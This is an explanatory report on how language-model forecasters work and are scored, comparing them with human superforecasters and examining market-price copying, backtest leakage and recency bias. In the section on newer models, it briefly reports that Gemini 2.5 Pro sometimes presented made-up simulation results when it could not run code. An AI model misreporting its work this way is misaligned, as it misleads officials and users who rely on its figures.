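# Systematic biases of language models used as forecasting and foresight aids for decision makers

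## How a language model makes a forecast, and who uses it

An AI forecaster is a language model, alone or with search and other tools, that estimates the probabilities of future events. For example, it might put the chance that a ceasefire holds until spring at 35%, usually with a page of reasons. Governments, companies and intelligence agencies have long paid people for such forecasts. They are now turning to AI, partly because it is cheap and partly because the best AI forecasters roughly match top human forecasters on short, well-defined questions, as Harford notes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

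A systematic bias is an error that tends in a predictable direction. It matters more than most single mistakes to someone who makes many decisions, because it does not average out over many forecasts. A ministry that relies on a tool that overestimates the risk of one kind of event, for example, will over-prepare for it year after year. Bias can enter through the evidence a system gathers, the way the model turns that evidence into a number, or what the reader does with the number.

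### From question to probability

Suppose an official in a foreign ministry types: "Will country X hold an election by June?"

Nobody could score an answer to that yet. Does a local election count? Does "by June" mean the first of the month or the last? What if the first round falls in June and the runoff in July? Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, treat a question as complete only when it fixes the event, the date and the rule for deciding what happened. They then write the forecast as

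π̂ = P(Z = 1 | Iₜ)

where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and Iₜ is the information available before the moment of forecasting.

Many systems begin by having the model rewrite the question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) prompts the model to rephrase and expand the question without losing any information. Delphi, an app that Flahavan describes in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, turns whatever the user enters into a yes-or-no question with explicit criteria. Small differences in wording can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. In January 2026, Delphi gave a 27% chance that a British chief constable would resign. He retired within hours, and Flahavan was not sure whether that counted as resigning.

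Once the question is settled, the system needs information about country X. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. That text may cover the country's constitution and its history of postponed votes, but not the president's dissolution of parliament last week. In a second stage, called post-training, developers use examples and feedback to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and answers in a helpful tone. For a general-purpose model, forecasting is at most a small part of either stage.

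The cutoff also complicates testing. If the result of an election was in the training text, a model can "predict" it from memory. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage, and distinguish it from feature leakage, where information from after the forecasting date gets into the material the system reads. Researchers guard against parametric leakage by checking what information the model already has. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a study of how AI forecasters respond to false news, tested each model on about 20 dated events from 2026 with search switched off, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

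A language model has to get recent news through retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and gives them to the model. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The model writes five search queries, and the system runs these along with the original question. Software converts queries and articles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the twenty articles closest to the query. The model then rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. In the standard version, it keeps up to ten articles rated 4 or higher and summarizes them in bullet points. A stricter version keeps only five, rated 5 or higher, and adds an instruction to consider base rates and discount speculation.

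By this point the system has discarded most of what has been written about country X. It selects documents by relevance, which is not the same as predictive value. It might keep a column guessing at the election date and discard a notice about the electoral commission's budget, even though the notice might be better evidence of when the election will be held.

Other systems leave more of the search to the model. xAI's Grok forecasting system for the ForecastBench benchmark lets the model decide when to search, up to six times per attempt, according to *One Fabrication Is Enough*. The agents in *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* get up to ten rounds of searching and reading, and typically make 10 to 20 tool calls over five or six minutes. This lets a system follow up a lead, such as a rumour that the opposition will boycott the vote, but an early impression can also shape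 what the system looks for next.

Next, the model reasons about the question and writes down a probability. Under the prompt in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, it first lists reasons why the answer might be no and rates the strength of each, then lists reasons why it might be yes. Some systems break the question into parts, such as whether parliament will pass the election law and, if it does, whether the commission can print ballots in time. For the probability itself, the instructions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, reserve 1.0 for absolute certainty that the event will happen and 0.0 for absolute certainty that it will not. The model produces this figure in the same way as the rest of its text, so training that makes its prose more cautious or more assured can also change its probabilities. The written reasons do not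 reliably explain the figure. Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent chain of steps can end in a conclusion those steps do not support, and that this is especially hard to catch in forecasting, where no one can yet look up the answer.

Because models usually choose their words partly at random, they can give a different number each time they are asked the same question. Most systems therefore ask several times and combine the answers. If five attempts at the election question give 55%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 90%, the median is 64%, while the one high figure pulls the mean up to 67%. The pipeline in *The Corroboration Illusion* takes the median of five forecasts, and the Grok system takes the mean of eight. The AIA Forecaster adds a further model run, called a supervisor, to look into disagreements among the individual forecasts, and then applies a statistical correction to the result. *LEAP* (2026)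 uses the language model to interpret each piece of evidence separately and an explicit probabilistic model to combine the interpretations, which makes it easier to trace how much each item counted.

According to Flahavan, a Delphi forecast costs between $0.20 and $2.00 and takes between 30 seconds and five minutes. Before such tools existed, someone who wanted a good probability on an obscure question needed either a busy prediction market or help from superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

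The case for using a language model is strongest when the evidence is mostly text, as it is for country X. Xu and colleagues find no established advantage for language models over specialised statistical models in extending a series of numbers, such as monthly electricity demand. They cite one experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems of this kind left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

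### Scoring the answer

In June, the forecast can be checked against whether country X has held its election. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the election took place and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

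The forecaster also gave 20% to a coup that did not happen, which scores 0.04, and 90% to a trade deal that fell through, which scores 0.81. The average over all three questions is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.81) / 3, or about 0.31. That is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time, even though two of the three forecasts pointed the right way, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome penalizes confident misses heavily.

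The score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating well. Suppose that seven in ten scheduled elections in a group of similar countries take place on time. That figure is the base rate, or how often events of the same kind have happened before. Someone who answers 70% for every country will be well calibrated as long as the pattern holds, but their forecasts won't show which elections are more likely to be delayed. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, drew a similar distinction at a conference session covered in Harvard Kennedy School's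 *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). He said that good forecasting depends on calibration and resolution, a quality close to discrimination.

A forecasting system's accuracy is hard to interpret without a base rate. The chief executive of Rhombus Power, a firm that sells "predictive" AI to the US military, claimed in an interview that about 25,000 (78%) of the roughly 32,000 predictions its system made in 2023 were accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department*. If nothing happened in 78% of those cases, a program that always answered "nothing will happen" would have been equally accurate.

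### Noise and bias

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score for different reasons. Suppose they forecast whether each of 100 governments will fall within the year, and 20 do. One forecaster says 35% every time, which is too high on average. The other says 5% for half the countries and 35% for the other half, effectively at random, so the average is correct at 20% but the individual forecasts don't show which governments are more likely to fall.

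For events that happen with frequency q, a forecaster's expected Brier score comes to

q(1 − q) + bias² + variance

where bias is the distance between the average forecast and q, and variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their own average. The first term, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, is what remains for anyone who cannot tell the countries apart. The gloomy forecaster adds a bias of 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. The jumpy one has no bias, but the scatter of 0.15 either side adds the same 0.0225. Both score 0.1825.

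Now ask several independent copies of each forecaster and take the mean of their answers.

| | One forecast | Mean of 5 | Mean of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy forecaster | 0.1825 | 0.1645 | 0.1609 |
| Gloomy forecaster | 0.1825 | 0.1825 | 0.1825 |

Averaging n independent forecasts divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. The average forecast of twenty-five gloomy forecasters is still 35%. Lowering their forecasts would help, but only someone who had compared enough of their past forecasts with outcomes would know to do that, and by how much. Bias and variance also affect decisions differently. If a ministry draws up evacuation plans whenever the forecast risk passes 30%, it will plan for all 100 countries if it uses the gloomy forecaster, and for a random 50 if it uses the jumpy one.

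Real AI forecasters make both random errors and errors that repeat from run to run. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, two runs of one forecaster on the same questions, with only the random seed changed, differed by 6 percentage points on average, even though each run already took the median of five forecasts. Combining more runs would reduce this random variation, but it would do much less to reduce the errors the runs share, because repeated runs of one model have the same training and often read many of the same articles.

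### Forecasting and foresight

Much of governments' work on the future is foresight, which means exploring possible futures without assigning them probabilities. Foresight teams scan for early signs of change and write scenarios. A team given country X might describe one future in which the vote goes ahead quietly, another in which the government postpones it on security grounds, and a third in which two candidates both claim to have won. The team would then ask whether the embassy's plans would work in each.

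The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an exercise of this kind, lays out five "plausible and stretching" futures for AI so that policymakers can test their assumptions and look for policies that work in more than one. "They are not predictions", the government said of the scenarios, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. It wanted departments to share a baseline for long-term planning. ESPAS, a foresight network of nine EU institutions and bodies, goes further and describes foresight as "much more about shaping the future than predicting it". A minister who gets five finished scenarios from a chatbot misses out on thinking through awkward possibilities with experts, which Harford describes as part of the value of the exercise.

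Officials want to know from a forecast how likely an event is and whether that has changed since last week. Human experts often avoid answering. At the Harvard session, Tetlock complained of phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, so the expert can never be shown to be wrong. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wanted predictive tools to support her up to the point of decision, with a human responsible from there. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, say intelligence analysts support policymakers mainly by forming judgments, preparing forecasts and generating insights.

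Researchers can score forecasts against outcomes to study bias, but they have no comparable test for a set of scenarios. If a model keeps proposing futures that resemble last month's headlines, a Brier score cannot measure that bias, and readers can easily overlook the futures it left out because they see only the ones it proposed.

### Who uses these tools

The best evidence on foresight work comes from a mid-2025 survey by the OECD and the World Economic Forum, published in the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). They surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, from government, business, academia and civil society, reached through their own professional networks and that of the Dubai Future Foundation. Two-thirds already used AI in their work. This probably overstates use among policy staff in general, because the respondents were interested in new methods and were reporting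 their own habits.

Among respondents who used AI, 69% applied it to analysing or clustering trends, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. Most used it to gather and summarise material for a human to interpret, which the survey's organisers call the first level. Fewer used it to suggest scenarios or criticise a draft, and very few had built it into the whole process. About half of respondents relied on off-the-shelf tools, most commonly Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT. In the private sector, 93% of respondents said they had the relevant skills, compared with 53% in the public sector.

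Respondents most liked the time saved. Their main worry, raised by 30%, was output they could not trust because it was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% mentioned hidden sources and reasoning, which can turn foresight work into checking the AI's output. Only 10% raised bias and the limits of the data, mainly the weight of English-language, Western and historical sources. Bias may have come up less often because users can notice an invented fact in a single document but have to compare many to see a consistent bias. Respondents also said that AI struggles with low-probability signals and possible disruptions, which are a large part of what foresight is for. Among those using AI, 27% said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it.

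There is less evidence of governments using language models specifically to produce probabilities. In the UK, ministers, special advisers and officials at the Treasury have HMT-GPT, an internal assistant built on Claude and ChatGPT, according to a ministerial answer of June 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). It is a general tool, but users could ask it how likely a recession is. The UK civil service Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis* describes three future scenarios. In one, ministers query analytical systems themselves. In another, AI predicts the results of policies and analysts help ministers interpret the forecasts.

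The US military already buys "predictive AI", a wider category than language models. Rhombus Power won a contract worth up to $200 million, and its chief executive has said that its platform predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead, "almost to the day". Kyle Rempfer reports in POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI* (2026), citing former employees, officials, emails and military assessments, that the company often failed to deliver what it advertised. A former vice president has also sued the company, alleging that it mishandled classified information to make products it sold abroad seem more capable. Rhombus says an outside law firm found no evidence to support the former executive's allegations.

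## How accurate AI forecasters are compared with people

A vendor's account of its own record, such as Rhombus Power's, is hard to compare with anyone else's. Public contests are easier to judge because the organisers set the questions before anyone knows the answers and publish the scores. Two of them, the benchmark ForecastBench and a series of tournaments on the online forecasting platform Metaculus, compare AI systems with highly skilled people. In both, the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters by the summer of 2026. People disagree about what this means, partly because ForecastBench's human scores date from 2024 and partly because AI systems could see prediction-market prices when they answered.

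### ForecastBench

ForecastBench takes its questions from nine sources. Five are collections of data, such as ACLED, which records armed conflicts, and FRED, which holds US economic statistics. Software turns these into "dataset questions" by filling in templates, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date than it is today. The other four sources are forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. These platforms supply "market questions", such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. Nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer, so a model cannot have learned them in training, as the research group Epoch AI notes.

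Since March 2026 the main score has been the Brier Index, a rescaled version of the Brier score:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

The three forecasts about country X in the previous section had an average Brier score of about 0.313. The square root of that is 0.56, so their index is 100 × (1 − 0.56) = 44. Answering 50% every time scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to clients, says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the conversion does not change anyone's rank. It makes the score easier to interpret. Harford explains that someone who put 68.9% on the right answer every time would score 68.9.

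That was the typical superforecaster's score when he wrote about the benchmark in autumn 2026. The best AI system had 68.8, ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.0967 for the superforecasters and about 0.0973 for the best AI system.

The people and the AI systems answered different questions, however. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and some questions are much easier than others. For example, almost anyone can forecast whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. In a simplified version of such an adjustment, a reference group of forecasters might have a Brier score of 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.12 on the 2026 ones. The newer questions would then appear to be easier by 0.03, so a new system's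 score of 0.10 on them would count as about 0.13 on the older ones. Any error in the estimate of difficulty would also affect the comparison between people and AI systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The institute, whose president is Tetlock, is the group behind the benchmark. It tested whether the leading systems were less accurate than the superforecasters' median forecast. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a gap real. A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are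 equal, because it can also result from having too few questions. The institute said that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

AI systems first matched superforecasters on dataset questions, in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only these questions. The institute had expected language models to do well on them because the models can quickly look up long data series and calculate base rates. It considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgment about one-off events. Superforecasters had kept a clear lead on market questions, which Good Judgment put at 80.3 to 75.8 earlier in the year. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions too.

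The institute planned to collect another round of superforecasts in autumn 2026, and Harford reported that it was still gathering new human forecasts. Until it publishes them, ForecastBench's comparison depends on the 2024 round and the adjustment for difficulty.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus recruits people for each new season of its contest, so the contest does not have this problem. Since 2024, it has set teams of professional forecasters, called Pros, against AI bots in a series now named FutureEval. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their records on its platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

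In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not get onto the team through lucky guesses on the 99 shared questions.

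For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.7), or −15.4. If it does not, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to "no", and the bots score 100 × ln(0.4 / 0.3), or +28.8. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

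| Season | Bot team's average score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 95% interval −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −1.25, the shortfall is about 1%. The bots showed no clear progress over the first four seasons, then closed almost the whole gap within a year. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the last step, from −1.25 to −0.26, is too small to count as further improvement. The summer p-value also implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots might really have been somewhat better or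 worse than the Pros.

The best individual people are still ahead of the best individual bots. When Metaculus ranked each forecaster separately in spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, even though the 274 bots had many more chances to place highly by luck than the ten Pros. But the ranking uses total points, so bots that miss questions because of technical faults rank lower. Adding more bots to a team does not help either. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros in summer.

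Better models and better software around them both seem to have helped the bots. Metaculus runs bots that share one short prompt but use different models. In all eight pairs of these bots, the version that did more reasoning beat the standard version. Yet in spring, for the first time, none of these simple bots finished in the top ten. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software around a model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised systems, and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. So far, the results showing parity with people come from specialised systems, whereas about half of the foresight experts in the OECD and World Economic Forum survey used off-the-shelf tools.

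The Metaculus Cup is a looser comparison, because people and bots enter it freely and choose which questions to answer. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. He compares these placings to exhibition results. He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

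A high rank among all entrants can also overstate a bot's skill. One of Metaculus's simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but most entrants answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, which put it in the lower half.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objections to ForecastBench are mostly about the benchmark's design, which anyone can examine. The company's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human score that has not been updated since July 2024. The institute concedes much of this, listing the old baseline first among its caveats and saying that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

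The superforecasters in that round also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. They usually discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites evidence from randomised trials that teams forecast better than individuals. ForecastBench does favour people in one respect, because it uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, and a crowd's median tends to be more accurate than any particular member. A reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute complained that this was unfair to a single language model. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

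The choice of questions is also disputed. Many depend on data series, where language models have an advantage, and Good Judgment thinks some market questions do too, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's clients, by contrast, ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data behind them. The institute accepts that dataset questions suit machines, which is why it emphasized Cassi's result on market questions. That result is weaker evidence of general judgment if many market questions also depend mainly on looking up records.

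Metaculus's spring results slightly support this objection. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but did better than the Pros on numeric questions, scoring +3.47. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, since only nine of the shared questions were multiple-choice.

AI developers also get many attempts, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists among the features that could overstate the skill of AI systems. Suppose fifty systems enter, all slightly worse than the superforecasters. Some will probably get lucky with the particular questions that come up, and the luckiest could finish ahead of the superforecasters, so reporting the best result would exaggerate that system's skill.

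The Metaculus tournaments avoid several of these faults. The human forecasts are current, people and bots answer the same questions, the people can talk to each other, and Metaculus uses separate questions to select the bot team. Good Judgment itself cited these contests, saying the Pros had led in all of them "by a large margin". That was roughly true until mid-2025, but not in the two seasons of 2026. There is therefore good evidence, even without ForecastBench, that bots and people are roughly equal on short-term questions.

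Neither contest shows how well AI forecasters would do against a team of superforecasters who follow a question for months. The Pros had to finish within three days, so they had little chance to gain from revising their forecasts. Good Judgment wants a new competition with continual updating, a range of time horizons and questions from real decision makers. In its client work, it has not found language models equal to superforecasters, though it says the sample is small.

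### Copying the market price

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 70 cents, the price implies a 70% chance that the event will happen. ForecastBench gives AI systems the current price along with a market question, so a system can do well by repeating the price. Good Judgment points to the institute's own earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

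The market price is a more demanding standard than a coin toss. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared those with enough resolved market questions against the prices they had been given. Of those compared, 442 would have been more accurate if they had copied the price exactly. None clearly beat the price after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close.

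If a forecaster and the market are equally accurate but make their mistakes on different questions, averaging their forecasts is usually better than using either alone. The forecaster is therefore useful even to someone who already knows the market price. An AI system that repeats the price gets the same score as the market but adds no information. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measured this added information over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. For leading language models, it stayed close to zero between 2024 and 2026 and did not increase as the models grew. Human superforecasters added at least ten times as much, although this estimate comes from the only round of human forecasts available.

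The Financial Times found similar behaviour when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did only as well as the market. In its reasons for its April 2026 forecast, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, superforecasters put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, when the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a single decision is weak evidence that 100% was a better forecast than one in the low 90s.

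Using a market price is sensible when there is one, but many of a government's questions have no market, such as whether a small neighbouring state will expel its auditors or whether a local water dispute will turn violent. If much of a system's score on market questions came from the price, that score overstates how well the system will do on questions without a market. The Metaculus results are somewhat reassuring because the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts and many of the questions were about narrow matters, but bots that search the web can still find prices for the more popular topics.

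### Backtests and leaked answers

The Financial Times ran its test as a backtest, asking the system about past events as though they had not happened yet. Developers like backtests because live contests are slow. They can try hundreds of old questions in an afternoon instead of, for example, waiting for elections to find out whether a new prompt improves election forecasts.

The danger is leakage, where the model sees information from after the forecast date. The Financial Times took account of the model's training cutoff, but it is harder to keep later information out of the search results. Suppose a developer asks a model whether country X will hold its election by June and allows only articles from before March. A newspaper may have updated one of those articles in July, or the page may have a sidebar of current headlines. Even an unaltered article from February can reveal the answer through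 its search ranking. If a search engine ranks a profile of an obscure candidate first because that candidate later won, the ranking contains later information.

The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes. Somebody who writes questions in July about the first half of the year will tend to think of things that happened. They might remember that the head of the electoral commission resigned, and so ask whether the head would resign by May. A system that leans towards "yes" would look skilful on such a set but do badly on live questions, where "no" is usually more common. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no".

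A small leak can raise a system's score considerably. A system as accurate as ordinary people on ForecastBench has an index of 62.8. If it found the answers to one question in ten, and those questions were of average difficulty, its index would rise to 64.7. That would close almost a third of the gap to the superforecasters without any improvement in forecasting. A leak can also lead developers to make a system worse. If the search results often contain the answer, the settings that give those results the most weight will score best in the backtest, and developers may then use those settings for live forecasts.

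When Metaculus asked bot makers what others should learn from their experience, one theme in the replies was not to trust naive backtests. Live questions are the safest test. Simulated worlds are another option because they have no news archive that could leak the answers.

### What an average leaves out

An official usually needs a forecast on one question, and the forecaster with the better average score will often do worse on it. In spring 2026, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. Their average scores were nearly level because the bots did better on most of the rest, often by larger margins.

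Even when the Pros were well ahead on average, the bots did much better on some questions. Metaculus asked both groups whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros gave a 78% chance and the bots gave 20%, and he did not attend. The Pros had given a lot of weight to his attendance in the previous two years and his association with Donald Trump, while the bots stayed closer to the status quo. The bots' head-to-head score on this question would be about +129. This does not show that the bots reasoned better, because events with a 78% chance fail to happen about one time in five.

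Forecasters with very different records can also have the same average score. Suppose one forecaster puts 69% on the right answer to each of a hundred questions, while another puts 95% on the right answer to ninety of them and 97% on the wrong answer to the other ten. Both have a Brier Index of 69. The first never gives a ministry much certainty. The second is usually right, but a ministry that acts on its forecasts will be badly unprepared ten times. If those ten are mostly wars or financial crises, the damage could outweigh the benefit of the other ninety forecasts.

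An AI system's record on questions like an official's own would be the most useful to that official, but it may not exist. Alexander reports that AI systems have done worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved within about five months, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system can forecast whether a government will last the decade.

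## Recency bias: too much weight on the latest data

Recency bias means giving the latest information more weight than its predictive value warrants. It is hard to measure in forecasts of real events. If a general resigns and an AI forecaster raises the chance of a coup from 5% to 20%, nobody can calculate whether the right figure was 8% or 30%. Researchers therefore also test forecasters on artificial series of numbers, for which they can calculate the best possible forecast.

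### Forecasting a number series

The standard test uses a series that follows the rule

x(t) = μ + ρx(t−1) + noise

Each value is a constant, μ, plus ρ times the previous value, plus random noise. The persistence, ρ, is the share of each shock that carries over to the next value. The latest value doesn't help forecast the next one when ρ = 0, but it is the best forecast when ρ = 1 and μ = 0.

Suppose the series shows how far monthly asylum applications from country X are above or below normal, with μ = 0 and ρ = 0.4. If applications were 10 above normal last month, the best forecast for this month is 0.4 × 10 = 4 above normal. A forecaster who predicts 7 is acting as if ρ were 0.7. Researchers call this implied ρ the forecaster's perceived persistence, and they estimate it from how much the forecaster's predictions change with the latest value across many forecasts. If it is higher than the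 true ρ, the forecaster is overreacting.

In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues showed about 200 online participants 40 past values of a series and asked them to forecast the next two, then repeated this for 40 rounds as new values came in. The participants overreacted, and did so more when the series' true persistence was low or when they had to forecast further ahead. Afrouzi and colleagues attribute this to imperfect use of past information.

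Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the experiment on six language models released in 2023 and 2024. They simulated 100 series at each of six levels of persistence, showed the models charts of the series and collected five rounds of forecasts for each. In one-step-ahead forecasts, the three larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had a perceived persistence close to the true value. The three smaller ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overreacted much as people do, especially when persistence was low. The larger models also overreacted when they forecast five steps ahead.

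Bini and colleagues did not test why the larger models did worse at the longer horizon. One possible reason is that a distant forecast should depend very little on the latest value. With ρ = 0.4, only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of a shock is left after five months, so the best forecast falls from 4 above normal at one month to 0.1 above normal at five. The forecaster must rely almost entirely on the long-run average, which it can only learn from older data.

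Calculating perceived persistence also magnifies small errors at this horizon. A model that forecasts 1 instead of 0.1 has a perceived persistence of 0.63, because 0.63⁵ × 10 is about 1. The same error of 0.9 in a forecast one month ahead would give only 0.49. The larger models' long-range forecasts may therefore have been less wrong than their perceived persistence suggests.

The larger models did worse when the prompt explained that the series followed the rule above, with a fixed ρ between 0 and 1. They then overreacted even when forecasting one step ahead. The same information made no difference to people.

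*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran a version of the experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and found overreaction at every level of persistence (ρ). The model forecast each value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead, and the researchers compared the revision with the error in the final forecast. When the model revised a forecast up by 10, the final forecast was on average 4.6 too high at ρ = 0 and 2.6 too high at ρ = 1.

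This measure does not fully separate overreaction from random error. A forecast that is too high by chance counts as both an upward revision and an overshoot. The researchers also asked the model to predict the change from the latest value rather than the next value itself, which may have encouraged it to start from the latest value.

Their test on real data gives clearer evidence of recency bias. They showed the same model a year of monthly returns for large US companies in the S&P 500 index, without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. An extra 10 percentage points of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 3.9 points, while the same gain a month earlier raised it by only 1.1. In reality, stocks that had just done well tended, if anything, to do slightly worse the next month.

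### Whether newer models overreact

These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and nobody appears to have published results of the number-series test for newer ones. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol on forecasting events in simulated worlds, which is a different task.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested several models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 from 2026. Each model had to identify which of eight invented proteins was present from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probability of each protein and the exact rules linking proteins to results, so the correct probabilities could be calculated with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The models' probabilities were far from correct when they had to answer immediately, but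 those of the newer models were almost exact when they could reason at length first.

In a harder version, the calculation required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for one, but when it could not run one, it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it did about as well as the ideal forecaster.

Recent models can therefore weigh evidence well when they know how reliable it is, but an official asking about country X can rarely tell them that. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models on combining prior knowledge with new data. The models changed their beliefs most after the first results, which seem to have replaced most of their prior beliefs. Later updates were closer to the right size. If the same happens in forecasting, a model could give too much weight to the first piece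 of news in a search, even if it weighs the rest sensibly.

### Revising a forecast as news arrives

News has no known ρ, so researchers need another standard for how far a forecast should move. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used the crowd of human forecasters on Metaculus. They assembled 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news article. They took new comments on a question as a sign that something might have changed, then chose the article from the preceding week that was closest in meaning to the comment. Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened and another as of the article's date, with the article added.

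The models generally changed their forecasts too little in response to news. Yuan and colleagues classified each change as up, down or no change, and the best model matched the crowd in 35% of cases, compared with 33% for picking at random. When the researchers asked only which way the news should push the forecast, without asking for probabilities, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from turning a judgment about the news into a number.

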